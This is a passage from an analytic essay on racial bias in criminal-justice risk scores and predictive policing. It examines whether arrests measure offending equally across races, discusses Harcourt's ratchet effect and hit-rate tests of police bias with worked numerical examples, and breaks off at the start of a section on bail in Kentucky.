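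The unequal errors arise because group A has more people with records and a higher base rate of rearrest. They would hurt the 30 people in group A who were not rearrested, but they do not show that the score uses the record to detect race. ProPublica's finding is therefore evidence of an unequal burden, but not that COMPAS relies on a strict proxy.

### Whether a model adds bias to its data

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that scores like COMPAS reproduce the racial bias in their data and also make it worse.

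The researchers used 60,789 COMPAS scores published by ProPublica, covering the risks of missing court, reoffending and violence. They estimated the effect of race by comparing Black people with otherwise similar people of other races. One method matched similar people across the two groups, another gave extra weight to kinds of people who were scarce in one group, and a third repeatedly divided the data into small sets of similar people. They found that, "all things equal", Black people's scores were 12 to 19 percent higher, depending on the method, and concluded that race caused the difference.

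They then trained a common statistical model on the same data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be high-risk in the original data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions.

The second result does not show that COMPAS itself adds bias to arrest data. The outcome in the original data was each person's COMPAS score, not whether police later arrested them, so the new model learned to imitate COMPAS. Its predictions had a wider racial gap than the original scores. To show that COMPAS adds bias, the researchers would have to compare the racial gap in its scores with the gap in the arrests it was built to predict.

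A model that imitates COMPAS can widen the gaps in COMPAS's ratings. Suppose COMPAS rates 60 of 100 unmarried men and 40 of 100 married men as high-risk, and a model must predict each man's rating from his marital status alone. The model is most accurate if it labels all the unmarried men high-risk and all the married men low-risk. It will be right 60 percent of the time, but a gap of 60 to 40 will have become a gap of 100 to 0. Something similar could happen with race if the model relied on factors correlated with it. This is a danger when officials turn probabilities into yes-or-no labels, so the finding is still a useful warning about how people build and use such models.

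The first result has a different weakness. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai write that they controlled for criminal history, but their list of variables includes no count of earlier arrests or convictions. It includes year of birth, marital status, whether the person was in jail or on probation, and a recommended level of supervision. Some of these are related to the record, but two people who match on all of them can still have very different records. Criminal history could therefore account for most of the 12 to 19 percent, as Harcourt, Skeem and Lowenkamp would all expect.

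Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also argue that criminal history affects the relationship between race and future arrest, and so reject Skeem and Lowenkamp's conclusion that bias in the PCRA is unlikely. This objection is weak because a mediator would also affect that relationship. Their better objection is that both studies rely on arrests, which may not measure offending equally well for people of different races.

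### Whether race can be separated from everything else

The phrase "all things equal" raises a deeper problem. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, examines what researchers mean when they say race caused an outcome.

Researchers usually define the effect of race by imagining that a prosecutor decides the same case twice, once believing the suspect is Black and once believing the suspect is white. If Y is the decision, b and w are the two perceived races, and x is everything else in the file, the effect is the average of Y(b, x) − Y(w, x) across many cases. Researchers often treat this average as a measure of racial discrimination.

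To calculate it, researchers have to decide what belongs in x. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this is often impossible to do cleanly, because how people perceive someone's race is partly made up of how they perceive the person's other traits, and vice versa. For example, a prosecutor may read a single loitering arrest as a youthful mistake in a white student's file and an identical entry as a sign of gang membership in a Black student's file. If a researcher treats the arrest as a "non-race" factor and holds it constant, that decision affects what the study will count as discrimination.

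They argue that every test for discrimination depends on two kinds of assumption, one about what race is in a particular society and one about what fair treatment requires, but they do not think this makes testing hopeless. Researchers rarely state either kind of assumption, and the technical language makes the results look more neutral than they are.

Their criticism applies to COMPAS in an unusual way, because a formula does not perceive anyone. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that COMPAS does not use race, so two people with the same answers and the same record must get the same score, whatever their race. If a study finds that race still makes a difference with "all things equal", it must have left out something the formula uses. The researchers can reasonably call the difference an effect of race only if they think the missing factor, probably the criminal record, differs between the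 groups because of how society treats Black people.

Skeem and Lowenkamp had to make a similar choice when they matched people by offence. They noted that the type of offence can reflect whom officials choose to pursue. Matching by offence makes the comparison fairer if convictions reflect only what people did. But if Black people have federal drug convictions partly because of where agents look for drugs, matching removes some of the racial effect the study was meant to measure.

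Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave the defence of particular assumptions to later work, so they do not say which of these choices is right. Some of the disagreement is moral, and data cannot settle it. Two people could agree that poverty led a man to steal and still disagree about whether a judge should hold his record against him. Part of it is factual, such as whether the police catch Black and white offenders equally often. Someone who believes they do has good reason to compare people with the same record, but anyone who thinks Black offenders are caught more often will think that this comparison hides part of the problem.

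## Whether arrests measure offending equally across races

Because risk scores use past arrests to predict new ones, unequal policing affects both the scores and the outcomes used to check them. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, its members score higher and are then rearrested more often, which can make the scores seem accurate. A researcher who tests for predictive bias by counting rearrests, as Skeem and Lowenkamp did, cannot detect this error and may conclude that the score is biased in the opposite direction.

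### An example with equal offending

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, of whom 400 are steady offenders and 600 never commit a crime. In any period, police arrest 60 percent of group A's offenders but 30 percent of group B's. A simple score rates people as high-risk if police arrested them in the first period and low-risk if not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People rated high-risk | 240 | 120 |
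| People rated low-risk | 760 | 880 |
| Offenders among those rated low-risk | 160 (21%) | 280 (32%) |
| Second-period arrests among those rated low-risk | 96 (12.6%) | 84 (9.5%) |

The score is too lenient towards group B, where almost a third of the people rated low-risk are offenders. But a researcher can see only the ratings and the arrests, not how many low-risk people are offenders. Police later arrest 12.6 percent of group A's low-risk members and 9.5 percent of group B's, so the score appears too lenient towards group A. A designer who relied on the arrests would raise group A's ratings, even though group A already has twice as many people rated high-risk for the same amount of crime.

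Real arrest rates depend heavily on the offence. Police usually have to look for drugs, while victims report many robberies.

### Marijuana

Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate. In a federal survey, 25.3 percent of Black adults and 24.4 percent of white adults had used it in the past year, a difference small enough to be due to chance (SAMHSA, *Marijuana Use or Opioid Misuse in the Past Year*, 2025). Yet the ACLU found, in a report on arrests from 2010 to 2018, that police arrested Black people for marijuana possession at 3.64 times the white rate, and that every state had a gap.

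More recent national figures are less reliable but suggest that the gap remains. Black people are about 14 percent of the population, but their share of marijuana possession arrests rose from 31 percent in 2013 to 41 percent in 2023, according to Filter's *Over 200,000 Arrests for Marijuana Possession in 2023, Per FBI Data*. It was 42 percent in 2024, according to Filter's *What the Latest Chaotic FBI Data Say About US Drug Arrests*. The 2024 share implies an arrest rate more than four times everyone else's. The FBI's figures have serious flaws, since many police departments do not submit complete data and some have reported civil violations as arrests.

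Arrests for marijuana possession are still common enough to affect many criminal records. Police made 200,960 of them in 2025, about 23 percent of all drug arrests, according to NORML's *Nearly 1 in 4 US Drug Arrests Are for Marijuana Possession* (2026). NORML campaigns for legalisation, but its figures come from the FBI.

In California, Black people were arrested for marijuana crimes at 6.4 times the white rate in 2025, up from 5.2 times in 2024, according to NORML's *Racial Disparity in Marijuana Arrests* (2026). This ratio is harder to interpret because California allows adults to possess marijuana. The remaining arrests are for conduct such as possessing more than the legal limit, which surveys of marijuana use do not measure.

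Surveys of use also count someone who smoked once at a friend's house the same as someone who buys marijuana on the street every day. The federal survey leaves out people in jail and homeless people outside shelters. But Black and white users' habits would have to be very different to explain a ratio of nearly four.

*The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result, using the same federal survey to estimate how often people who admitted to drug offences or impaired driving were arrested. Black and Hispanic men had higher arrest rates than white men who admitted to the same kinds of offence.

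Marijuana arrests are not typical of all drug arrests, however. In 2024 Black people made up 32 percent of arrests for possessing opium or cocaine. In the largest category, a catch-all with almost 340,000 possession arrests, they made up 17 percent, according to Filter. Applying the marijuana ratio to all drug arrests would greatly overstate the racial gap.

### Speeding

Drug surveys depend on what people admit, but phone location data can measure a driver's speed directly. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (Aggarwal et al., 2025) uses data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. The Lyft app recorded their positions every ten seconds, and the researchers matched these data with the state's records of speeding tickets, so they could compare drivers whether or not an officer had stopped them. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic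 minorities were 24 to 33 percent more likely than white drivers to get a ticket, and they paid 23 to 34 percent more in fines.

Accident and re-offence rates did not explain why officers ticketed minority drivers more often, so the researchers attributed the gap to prejudice. But the same gap would appear if officers wrongly believed that minority drivers were more likely to crash or speed again, and location data cannot show what an officer believed.

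*Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (Ford School of Public Policy, 2025) describes a study of Lyft drivers that included only about 1,400 speeding tickets. Lyft drivers have a strong reason to avoid tickets. A computer model inferred their race from information such as photographs and names, and random errors in the model would probably make the racial gap in ticketing look smaller than it was.

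According to Knox and Mummolo's *New data fill long-standing gaps in the study of policing* (2025), the tickets came from the Florida Highway Patrol. City police vary much more. Cai, Gaebler and colleagues' *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (2022) compared nearly 800,000 speeding stops in ten cities with speeds recorded on about 25 million trips. People sped about as much in mostly white neighbourhoods as in others. After adjusting for driving and speeding, the researchers estimated that a police beat where 75 percent of residents were not white had about 20 percent more speeding stops than one where 75 percent were white.

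That average combines opposite patterns. By the same estimates, the mostly non-white beat would have almost three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, but only a little over half as many in Houston. In each city, the police also made between 56 and 76 percent of their speeding stops in places with 10 percent of the residents. A commander could therefore change a city's racial gap in stops by moving a few patrol cars, even if every officer treated all drivers alike.

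Speeding tickets rarely affect a risk score, but they are useful here because researchers can measure speeding directly, which they cannot do for most offences. The police response only loosely matched actual speeding.

### Violence

Many researchers consider arrests for violence the fairest available measure of offending, because police have less freedom to let a violent suspect go and often learn of a robbery from the victim, who may be able to describe the robber. The best support for this view comes from the National Crime Victimization Survey, in which a sample of households describe crimes against them, including crimes they never reported to police. The racial mix of the violent offenders they describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest for violent crimes.

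A match in the totals could still hide differences between places or crimes. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, looked for such differences in police records of almost 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. These are the percentages that led to an arrest:

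| Offence | White offender | Black offender |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |

In these records, arrests understate violence by Black offenders more than violence by white offenders, which is the reverse of the pattern for marijuana.

Most of the difference in arrest rates comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In Nashville, police made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of the state's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate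 for Black offenders.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into assaults and robberies with Black victims. This would fit Randall Kennedy's argument that the state has failed to protect Black Americans from crime. Residents who distrust the police may also be less willing to help them, although the share of cases closed because the victim didn't cooperate was about the same regardless of the races of the people involved. Record-keeping could also matter, because a department that leaves out incidents that didn't end in an arrest will appear to catch nearly everyone.

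Police can still discriminate in cities where the overall arrest rates are similar. Fogliato and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that when Black and white people committed a violent crime together, police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders.

These differences affect risk scores even if no officer discriminates. A simple assault in Nashville is about twice as likely to lead to an arrest as one in Memphis. A score based on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate the risk that offenders in Memphis, most of whom are Black, will commit another assault.

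### From unequal arrests to unequal scores

Zilka and colleagues tried to measure how much unequal enforcement affects risk scores. They used court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, to calculate four scores for each of 10,000 people. Two were the Public Safety Assessment's scales for a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The other two were a pretrial score from Virginia and a British score that predicts reconviction. When they matched Black and white people by age, sex and recorded arrests, the racial gaps in the scores were small.

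They then estimated how many crimes the records had missed. The total number of crimes equals the number of arrests divided by the share of crimes that led to an arrest. For example, if police made 100 drug arrests in a group, its members committed 2,000 drug offences if police caught 5 percent of them, but 1,000 if police caught 10 percent.

The researchers took arrest rates from national surveys of drug users and crime victims. A computer assigned the missing crimes at random to people in the sample, giving more to those with more arrests for the same type of crime. The researchers then matched people again, this time by their total number of crimes, real and simulated. The table gives the Black-white gap as a percentage of each score's full range:

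| Score | Matched by arrests | Matched by estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| PSA, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| PSA, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| British reconviction score | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia pretrial score | 2.8 | 10.7 |

A gap of 7.1 percent is a little over a third of a point on the PSA's scale from 1 to 6. The gap would be about that size if one in three Black defendants scored one point higher than white defendants with the same estimated crimes, and the rest scored the same.

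The arrest rates the researchers used made a wider gap likely from the start. If police catch a larger share of one group's offences, people who have committed the same number of crimes will have different records. The size of the effect is more informative, but it is less certain because arrest rates in Harris County may differ from national ones and nobody knows who committed the unrecorded crimes. The Black-white gap persisted when the researchers changed their assumptions about how those crimes were distributed. They found no similar increase for Hispanic people, but the victim survey had too little data to estimate separate Hispanic arrest rates.

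The effect may also be smaller today. The records date from 1992 to 2012, and the researchers thought drug and impaired-driving offences were a likely cause of the large gap on the PSA's new-arrest scale. Police made more than 870,000 marijuana arrests in 2007 but about 218,000 in 2025, according to NORML, although the FBI changed how it collects the data in 2021.

### Real differences in violence

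Some of the racial gap in criminal records reflects real differences in violence, so unequal enforcement cannot explain all of it. The clearest evidence is homicide, because a killing leads to a death certificate whether or not police arrest anyone. Death certificates show that Black Americans die by homicide at several times the white rate. The Bureau of Justice Statistics report *Homicide Trends in the United States, 1980–2008* put the ratio at about six to one. In Fogliato's records, at least four-fifths of murders involved a victim and an offender of the same race, so a large gap among victims implies a large gap among killers.

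Robbery also shows a large racial gap. The offender was Black in 76 percent of the robberies that Fogliato and colleagues studied. Victims can be mistaken about an offender's race, and the study covered only lone-offender robberies that came to the attention of police in 16 states. But the household survey, which does not depend on police records, also points to a real difference in offending.

This is a serious objection to attributing every racial gap in risk scores to policing. If violence is more common in one group, an accurate forecast of violence will rate more of its members as high-risk. A judge who ignores the forecast may release people who go on to hurt others, and many of their victims will belong to the same group. Correcting for violent crimes that led to no arrest might even raise some Black defendants' scores for violence, since police make so few arrests in places like Memphis.

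In the 1890s, Hoffman wrongly attributed a real difference in offending to race itself. Many criminologists attribute it to segregation and poverty. The sociologists Robert Sampson and William Julius Wilson argued in 1995 that violence has the same causes among Black and white people. But segregation makes poor Black families far more likely than poor white families to live in neighbourhoods where most people are poor and many are out of work.

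Sampson, Morenoff and Raudenbush (2005) tested this kind of explanation in *Social Anatomy of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Violence*. They interviewed nearly 3,000 young people in Chicago about violence they had committed, so the results did not depend on arrests. The odds of committing violence were 85 percent higher for Black participants than for white ones. Neighbourhood conditions, parents' marital status and how recently the family had immigrated accounted for more than 60 percent of the gap. Some of the gap remained unexplained, and families in different neighbourhoods may differ in ways the researchers did not measure. Even so, a fixed racial trait would not easily explain a gap that shrinks this much when circumstances are taken into account.

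The evidence on violence does not justify using all arrests as a measure of crime. A score that predicts any arrest combines robbery with marijuana possession and other offences that police find mainly by looking for them. Arrests for low-level crimes such as vagrancy and drug possession rose from 2024 to 2025 while violent crime fell, according to an advocacy group's analysis in NPR's *2025 policing trend* (2026).

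### Mayson's proposal

Mayson argues that an accurate score will reproduce the racial inequality in past arrests, whether it came from policing or from real differences in offending. She compares prediction to a mirror. A judge's intuition reflects the same past as a formula, but less clearly, so she thinks abandoning the formulas would only make the inequality harder to see.

She also objects to adjusting scores to match designers' beliefs about true offending rates, because those rates are generally unknown. Zilka's study supports her caution, since it needed two national surveys and a simulation to produce even a rough estimate for one county.

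Mayson argues that courts should be clearer about which risks matter. If they care about serious crime but have no data that fairly represent it, they should not try to predict it, and they should not predict "any arrest" instead just because arrests are easier to count. The PSA's scale for a new arrest would be hard to defend under this rule. Arrests for violence are a better measure, but the difference between Memphis and Nashville suggests that they could also fail to represent serious crime fairly.

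If the data are good enough, Mayson wants officials to respond to risk with support rather than restraint "whenever possible". A court could give someone likely to miss a hearing a reminder and a lift instead of jailing them. This might reduce the risk itself, and a person wrongly rated as high-risk would lose very little.

Offering support instead of jail would also change who suffers from unequal policing. In the two-group example, the 240 high-risk people in group A would get help, and the 280 offenders in group B whom police had missed would not.

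Her proposal is easiest to apply to missed court dates and minor offences. A lift to court does not protect a woman whose former partner is threatening to shoot her. Treatment also becomes a restraint if missing an appointment means jail. Judges will still want to detain some people who seem likely to commit serious violence. As long as segregation and poverty make such violence more common among Black Americans, judges who rely on even an accurate forecast will detain a larger share of Black defendants than of white ones.

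## How targeting by risk can confirm itself

In Harcourt's ratchet effect, targeting a group seems to justify targeting it more. Simple arithmetic shows how this can build up over time. Harcourt also argued that targeting a group with a high crime rate can increase crime overall.

### The ratchet, round by round

Harcourt's example, as summarised in Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling*, is a city of a million people, with 200,000 in a minority (group A) and the other 800,000 in group B. Eight percent of A and 6 percent of B commit some offence, such as carrying drugs, so A makes up 25 percent of the offenders. If police stop 10,000 people at random, they catch 160 offenders from A and 480 from B, so A also makes up 25 percent of those caught.

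Suppose police instead make 40 percent of their stops in group A. They catch 680 offenders instead of 640, and 47 percent of them belong to A. The table extends the example to a police force that matches each round of stops to A's share of the previous round's catches:

| Round | Stops of A | Caught from A | Caught from B | A's share of those caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random stops | 2,000 | 160 | 480 | 25% |
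| 1 | 4,000 | 320 | 360 | 47% |
| 2 | 4,706 | 376 | 318 | 54% |
| 3 | 5,424 | 434 | 275 | 61% |
| 10 | 8,988 | 719 | 61 | 92% |

Nobody's behaviour changes between rounds. A's share rises because police count the difference in offending twice. They stop more members of A because A offends more, and each member of A they stop is also more likely to be an offender. Total catches rise from 680 to 780, so a commander has good reason to think the policy is working.

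If both groups offend at 6 percent, A's share stays at 40 percent in every round and never falls to A's true share of offenders, which is now 20 percent. The original imbalance may have come from prejudice or the location of a police station. Either way, the arrest figures will match it for as long as police base their targeting on those figures.

Harcourt worked through an earlier version in his 2003 article on parole scores. A minority made up 25 percent of a city's young men and 45 percent of its prisoners, and police began by making 45 percent of their stops among the minority. The minority's share of new jail admissions was 67 percent in the first year, then 82, 90, 93 and 94 percent in the next four.

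In this version, each extra person in jail meant one fewer offender on the street. By the fifth year, the minority's offending rate had fallen from 4.95 to 2.46 percent, slightly below the majority's 2.52 percent. By then, police were making 93 percent of their stops among the minority, even though it offended slightly less. But the total number of offenders had fallen by 9 percent, which supporters of profiling could fairly call a success. If the calculation ran for a sixth year, the minority's share of admissions would start to fall, though only by about a tenth of a percentage point.

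### When the ratchet stops

Harcourt expects the ratchet to work where police have limited resources, crime is plentiful and there is no good measure of offending apart from police records. Drug possession, gun carrying and public drinking fit these conditions much better than homicide does. If Washington's police used open-container charges from the 2025 surge to plan their patrols, they would be responding to a rise that more policing had probably caused.

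Police could stop the ratchet by dividing catches by stops. In the first round, they catch 320 people in 4,000 stops of A and 360 in 6,000 stops of B, which gives the correct offending rates of 8 and 6 percent. The same calculation works in the tenth round. Real stops are harder to compare, because officers choose people who look suspicious and may judge the two groups differently. In *Against Prediction*, Harcourt argues that only random searches allow a proper comparison of offending rates.

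Police could also fix A's share of stops at 25 percent, its true share of offenders. A's share of those caught would then stay at 31 percent, which is too high but not rising. Harcourt objects that nobody knows which year's figures to use, since the Black share of state prison admissions more than doubled between 1926 and 1991. Witnesses' descriptions of offenders are a better guide than arrests, because their number does not rise when police stop more people. Howard Safir, a former New York police commissioner, used such descriptions to defend his department's stops. But a robbery victim's description is little help in judging who is carrying drugs.

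The ratchet also stops if extra searches of a group become less productive. In 1998 and early 1999, New York police made one arrest for every 9.5 Black people they stopped and one for every 7.9 white people. A department that followed only its arrest figures would have gradually reduced the Black share of its stops. Harcourt knew of these figures and suggested that extreme profiling had lowered the success rate. But the ratchet as he modelled it can't explain why the imbalance in New York's stops persisted at that time.

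The law professor Yoram Margalioth makes a more basic objection in *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2008). He argues that the ratchet occurs only if police make an obvious mistake. If they want to catch as many offenders as possible and believe stops will deter nobody, they should stop only members of A from the beginning. They would catch 800 people in the first round, more than in any round in the table.

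Margalioth is right about an ideal planner, but his correction would immediately raise A's share of those caught to 100 percent. Real police departments are also likely to move gradually. Harcourt quotes the criminologist Michael Tonry, who pointed out that departments judge officers by their arrests. If an officer can make six drug arrests a month in one neighbourhood and two in another, he has good reason to keep returning to the first, even if nobody calculates a group's offending rate.

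### Software and lists

In the 2010s, researchers began to test whether software would produce the same effect. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) examined PredPol, a program that predicted where crime would happen next, by applying its published method to drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. The program would have sent officers mainly to poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, and would have exposed Black residents to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would record extra crime wherever the program sent them, its predictions concentrated even more on the same places.

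Ensign and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a neighbourhood. Police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, and add another of that colour if they find a crime there. If one neighbourhood has even slightly more crime, its colour eventually makes up nearly all the balls in the urn. If both have the same amount, the proportions settle at values that depend on the starting balls and early luck.

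The solution is to give less weight to crimes found in heavily patrolled places. If police visit one neighbourhood nine times as often as another, each crime they find there should count a ninth as much, so that the extra patrols don't inflate its total. Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes reported by residents weakened the feedback, but removing it still required a correction of this kind.

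These were simulations, and a field experiment gave a more reassuring result. Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) studied a trial in Los Angeles in which officers patrolled from a map made by software on some days and by human analysts on others, with the days assigned at random. The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly. Two of the researchers had helped to found PredPol, but the random assignment makes the comparison hard to dismiss. The trial showed that the software was no more unequal than the analysts, but the analysts might have been following a ratchet of their own. The software also predicted burglary and car theft, which victims usually report, rather than drug crime.

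Chicago's police scored people instead of places. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) followed 426 people whom the department had listed as most at risk of involvement in a shooting. They were no more likely to be shot than similar people, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting. The researchers suspected that officers had used the list to look for suspects. If so, the scores contributed to arrests that could later raise the same people's scores.

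Harcourt noted that his 2003 calculation would apply to people with convictions as well as to a racial group. Suppose two men on probation both smoke marijuana on weekends. One has a longer record and a higher risk score, so his probation officer tests him every week, while the other man's officer tests him twice a year. The first man is far more likely to fail a test, and a failed test lengthens his record and raises his next score. If Black people on probation have longer records on average, this would widen the racial gap even if no official considered race. A fixed points table like the Public Safety Assessment's limits the effect, because new arrests can change a person's points but not how many points each factor is worth.

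### The hit-rate defence

Some economists argue that police may search one race more often without being prejudiced. On a stretch of Interstate 95 in Maryland, Black people were 18 percent of motorists but 63 percent of the drivers whose cars police searched. Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, proposed a way to tell whether the cause was prejudice or a wish to make as many arrests as possible. Their test relies on the hit rate, the share of searches that find drugs, and has four premises:

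1. Officers want to catch as many drivers with drugs as they can, after allowing for the cost of each search.
2. Drivers carry drugs less often when a search becomes more likely.
3. Officers can always switch to the kind of driver most likely to have drugs.
4. A prejudiced officer behaves as if searching a Black driver costs less, and so accepts a lower chance of finding anything.

If officers found drugs on 40 percent of the Black drivers they searched and 30 percent of the white drivers, they would search more Black drivers. Black drivers would respond by carrying drugs less often, until the hit rate, the share of searches that found drugs, was the same for both groups. Equal hit rates would mean that officers were not prejudiced, no matter how unequal the number of searches was. A lower hit rate for Black drivers would mean that officers kept searching them even though searches of white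 drivers found drugs more often.

In Knowles and colleagues' model, a driver gains *u* from carrying drugs if no one searches the car and loses *j* if someone does. Carrying stops being worthwhile when the chance of a search reaches *u*/(*u* + *j*). A driver who could gain $100 or lose $900 will be deterred by a chance above 10 percent. If another driver could gain $200 or lose $800, the chance must exceed 20 percent to deter them. Officers with no prejudice would therefore search the second kind of driver twice as often.

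On Interstate 95, police found drugs in 34 percent of searches of Black drivers, 32 percent of searches of white drivers and 11 percent of searches of Hispanic drivers, according to Knowles and colleagues. By their test, officers were prejudiced against Hispanic drivers but not Black drivers. But if officers cared only about large drug finds, the same test suggested bias against white drivers.

The finding did not hold across the state. Sanga (2009), in *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied the test to all searches by Maryland's state police, about two-thirds of which were away from Interstate 95. From 1995 to 1999, the hit rate was 35 percent for white drivers, 29 percent for Black drivers and 10 percent for Hispanic drivers. Sanga suggested that police might have changed their behaviour on Interstate 95 because of a lawsuit over racial profiling there. In data from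 1995 to 2006, location explained only about a fifth of the Black-white gap.

The premises are also open to question, because police never see many of the people who carry drugs. Dharmapala's article, also titled *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, allowed for this and for differences in the seriousness of offences. With these changes, the Interstate 95 figures were consistent with either prejudice against Black men or no prejudice.

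### How police can catch more people while crime rises

Harcourt's main reply is that police exist to reduce crime, and a high hit rate does not show that they are doing so. If police watch one group more closely, they must watch everyone else less closely, and some of those people may start to offend. The effect on crime depends on each group's elasticity of offending, or how much its offending changes when policing changes. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11*, Harcourt (2006) objects that the economists assume in their model that both groups respond equally.

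Suppose that group A has 20,000 members and group B has 80,000, with the same offending rates as before. Police switch from random stops to making 40 percent of their 10,000 stops in group A. A's offending rate falls by one percentage point, and B's rises by half a point:

| | Random stops | 40% of stops in group A |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders in A | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Offenders in B | 4,800 | 5,200 |
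| All offenders | 6,400 | 6,600 |
| Offenders caught | 640 | 670 |

Police catch 30 more people, but there are 200 more offenders.

Crime rises in the table only because B is twice as responsive as A to a change in the chance of being stopped. Diggit Magazine suggests that crime rises because the majority is much larger, but size alone is not enough. Moving 2,000 stops from B to A raises each A member's chance of a stop by ten percentage points and lowers each B member's by two and a half. If both groups responded equally to each point, B's offending would rise by a quarter of a point, or 200 people, exactly offsetting the fall in A's.

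It is unknown whether real majorities respond more to policing than minorities do. The statistician Shalizi, in *Harcourt contra divinationem*, suggests that a minority with few legal ways to earn a living might respond less. He finds Harcourt's logic convincing but says that "we have literally no idea" what the real elasticities are. Harcourt acknowledges that data on police searches do not measure them. Moskos, a sociologist and former police officer, finds Harcourt's argument more intriguing in theory than in practice.

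Some evidence suggests that offenders adapt. After American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but researchers cited by Harcourt found that assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. This shows attackers changing their methods, which is different from people in an unwatched group turning to crime. Harcourt concluded that nobody knew whether profiling young Muslim men would reduce terrorism or increase it.

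Margalioth accepts that deterrence matters but thinks it can be a reason to profile differently. *Targeting the Majority* (2006), which he wrote with Tomer Blumkin, argues that police should concentrate on people who are close to undecided about committing a crime, who may not belong to the group with the most crime. In the example, police could reduce crime by moving stops from group A to group B. This answers Harcourt's claim that targeting must be given up, but police would need to know the elasticities, or how much each group's offending responds to policing.

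The ratchet and the elasticity argument are also in tension, because the ratchet is strongest when nobody responds to policing, while targeting can increase crime only if some people do. If A's offending fell below B's, A's share of catches would start to shrink. Both effects can still occur together, but more weakly. In the table above, A makes up 42 percent of those caught after the switch, slightly more than its share of stops, although its true share of offenders has fallen to 21 percent.

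### Choosing at random

Harcourt proposes a presumption against prediction, with police selecting people at random instead. If police search every hundredth car, each driver faces the same chance of a search, and the results show how common an offence is in each group. Random selection would stop the ratchet whether it began with prejudice or with a real difference in offending. It would not erase older records or change the history that, according to Gross, gives the ratchet its strength against Black Americans.

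One drawback is that police would catch fewer people with the same number of searches, 640 instead of 680 in Harcourt's city. The loss could matter more for serious offences. Barnes (2005) modelled what Maryland police would find if they ignored race. She found that race was the strongest predictor of who was trafficking drugs, but also that profiling had drawbacks.

Equal treatment could also require more searches. Suppose it takes a 20 percent chance of being searched to deter the 20,000 people in group A, and a 10 percent chance to deter the 80,000 in group B. Police who can treat the groups differently need 12,000 searches. If they must search both groups at the same rate, they need 20,000, and the extra 8,000 searches are all of people in group B. Knowles and colleagues also analysed this trade-off, but found that a colour-blind rule could be more efficient in some circumstances.

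Random selection suits airports and road checks better than most police work. Moskos points out that it would do little in a neighbourhood where nearly everyone belongs to a minority, because random stops there would still fall on that minority. Commanders would also have to choose neighbourhoods at random, which would mean sending officers away from places where residents were asking for help. American law also limits random stops. In *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against roadblocks whose main purpose was to find drugs, even though police stopped cars in a set order.

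Harcourt would extend randomness to punishment, where it is harder to defend. A judge cannot reasonably draw lots to decide whether to jail a man who has threatened to kill his former partner.

Police could check their targeting by making a small share of their stops at random. If they made 1,000 of their 10,000 stops at random and still drew 40 percent of the rest from A, they would expect to catch 676 people instead of 680. The random stops would include only about 200 members of A, too few to distinguish an offending rate of 8 percent from one of 6 percent in a single year. Over several years, however, the random stops would give the department a measure of offending that did not depend on its earlier choices.

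## What happened to racial gaps where risk scores were adopted

Harcourt predicted in 2010 that using risk tools to cut prison populations would "unquestionably aggravate" their racial imbalance. Virginia's courts had already been using a risk score for eight years, and other courts soon adopted scores too, so researchers have been able to check what happened to racial gaps.

To judge risk scores fairly, we have to compare them with what judges and parole boards do without a score, since they read the criminal record either way. Prison Policy Initiative's *Summary of research studies related to racial disparities in pretrial detention* (2019) includes a study of felony cases from 1990 to 2006 in large American counties, where courts held 41.6 percent of Black defendants and 34.4 percent of white defendants before trial. The gap grew to about nine points when the researchers adjusted for the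 county, the year and the chance of flight or rearrest, but they found no good evidence of bias once they accounted for expected violent crime. Whatever its cause, the gap existed years before the PSA, so a similar gap in a court that uses the PSA would not show that the score did any harm.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, describe a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm made the detention decisions. It suggested that racial disparities could fall, and that crime could fall by up to 24 percent without any increase in the jail population.

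Judges still make the decisions in courts that use risk scores. The racial gap can widen because Black defendants receive higher scores more often, or because judges follow the scores for some defendants and ignore them for others.

### Bail in Kentucky

Before June 2011, Kentucky judges setting bail could hear whether a defendant was rated low, moderate or high risk, but the state did not tell them how to use the rating. A new law then recommended bail without payment for everyone rated low or moderate, while the scoring method stayed the same.

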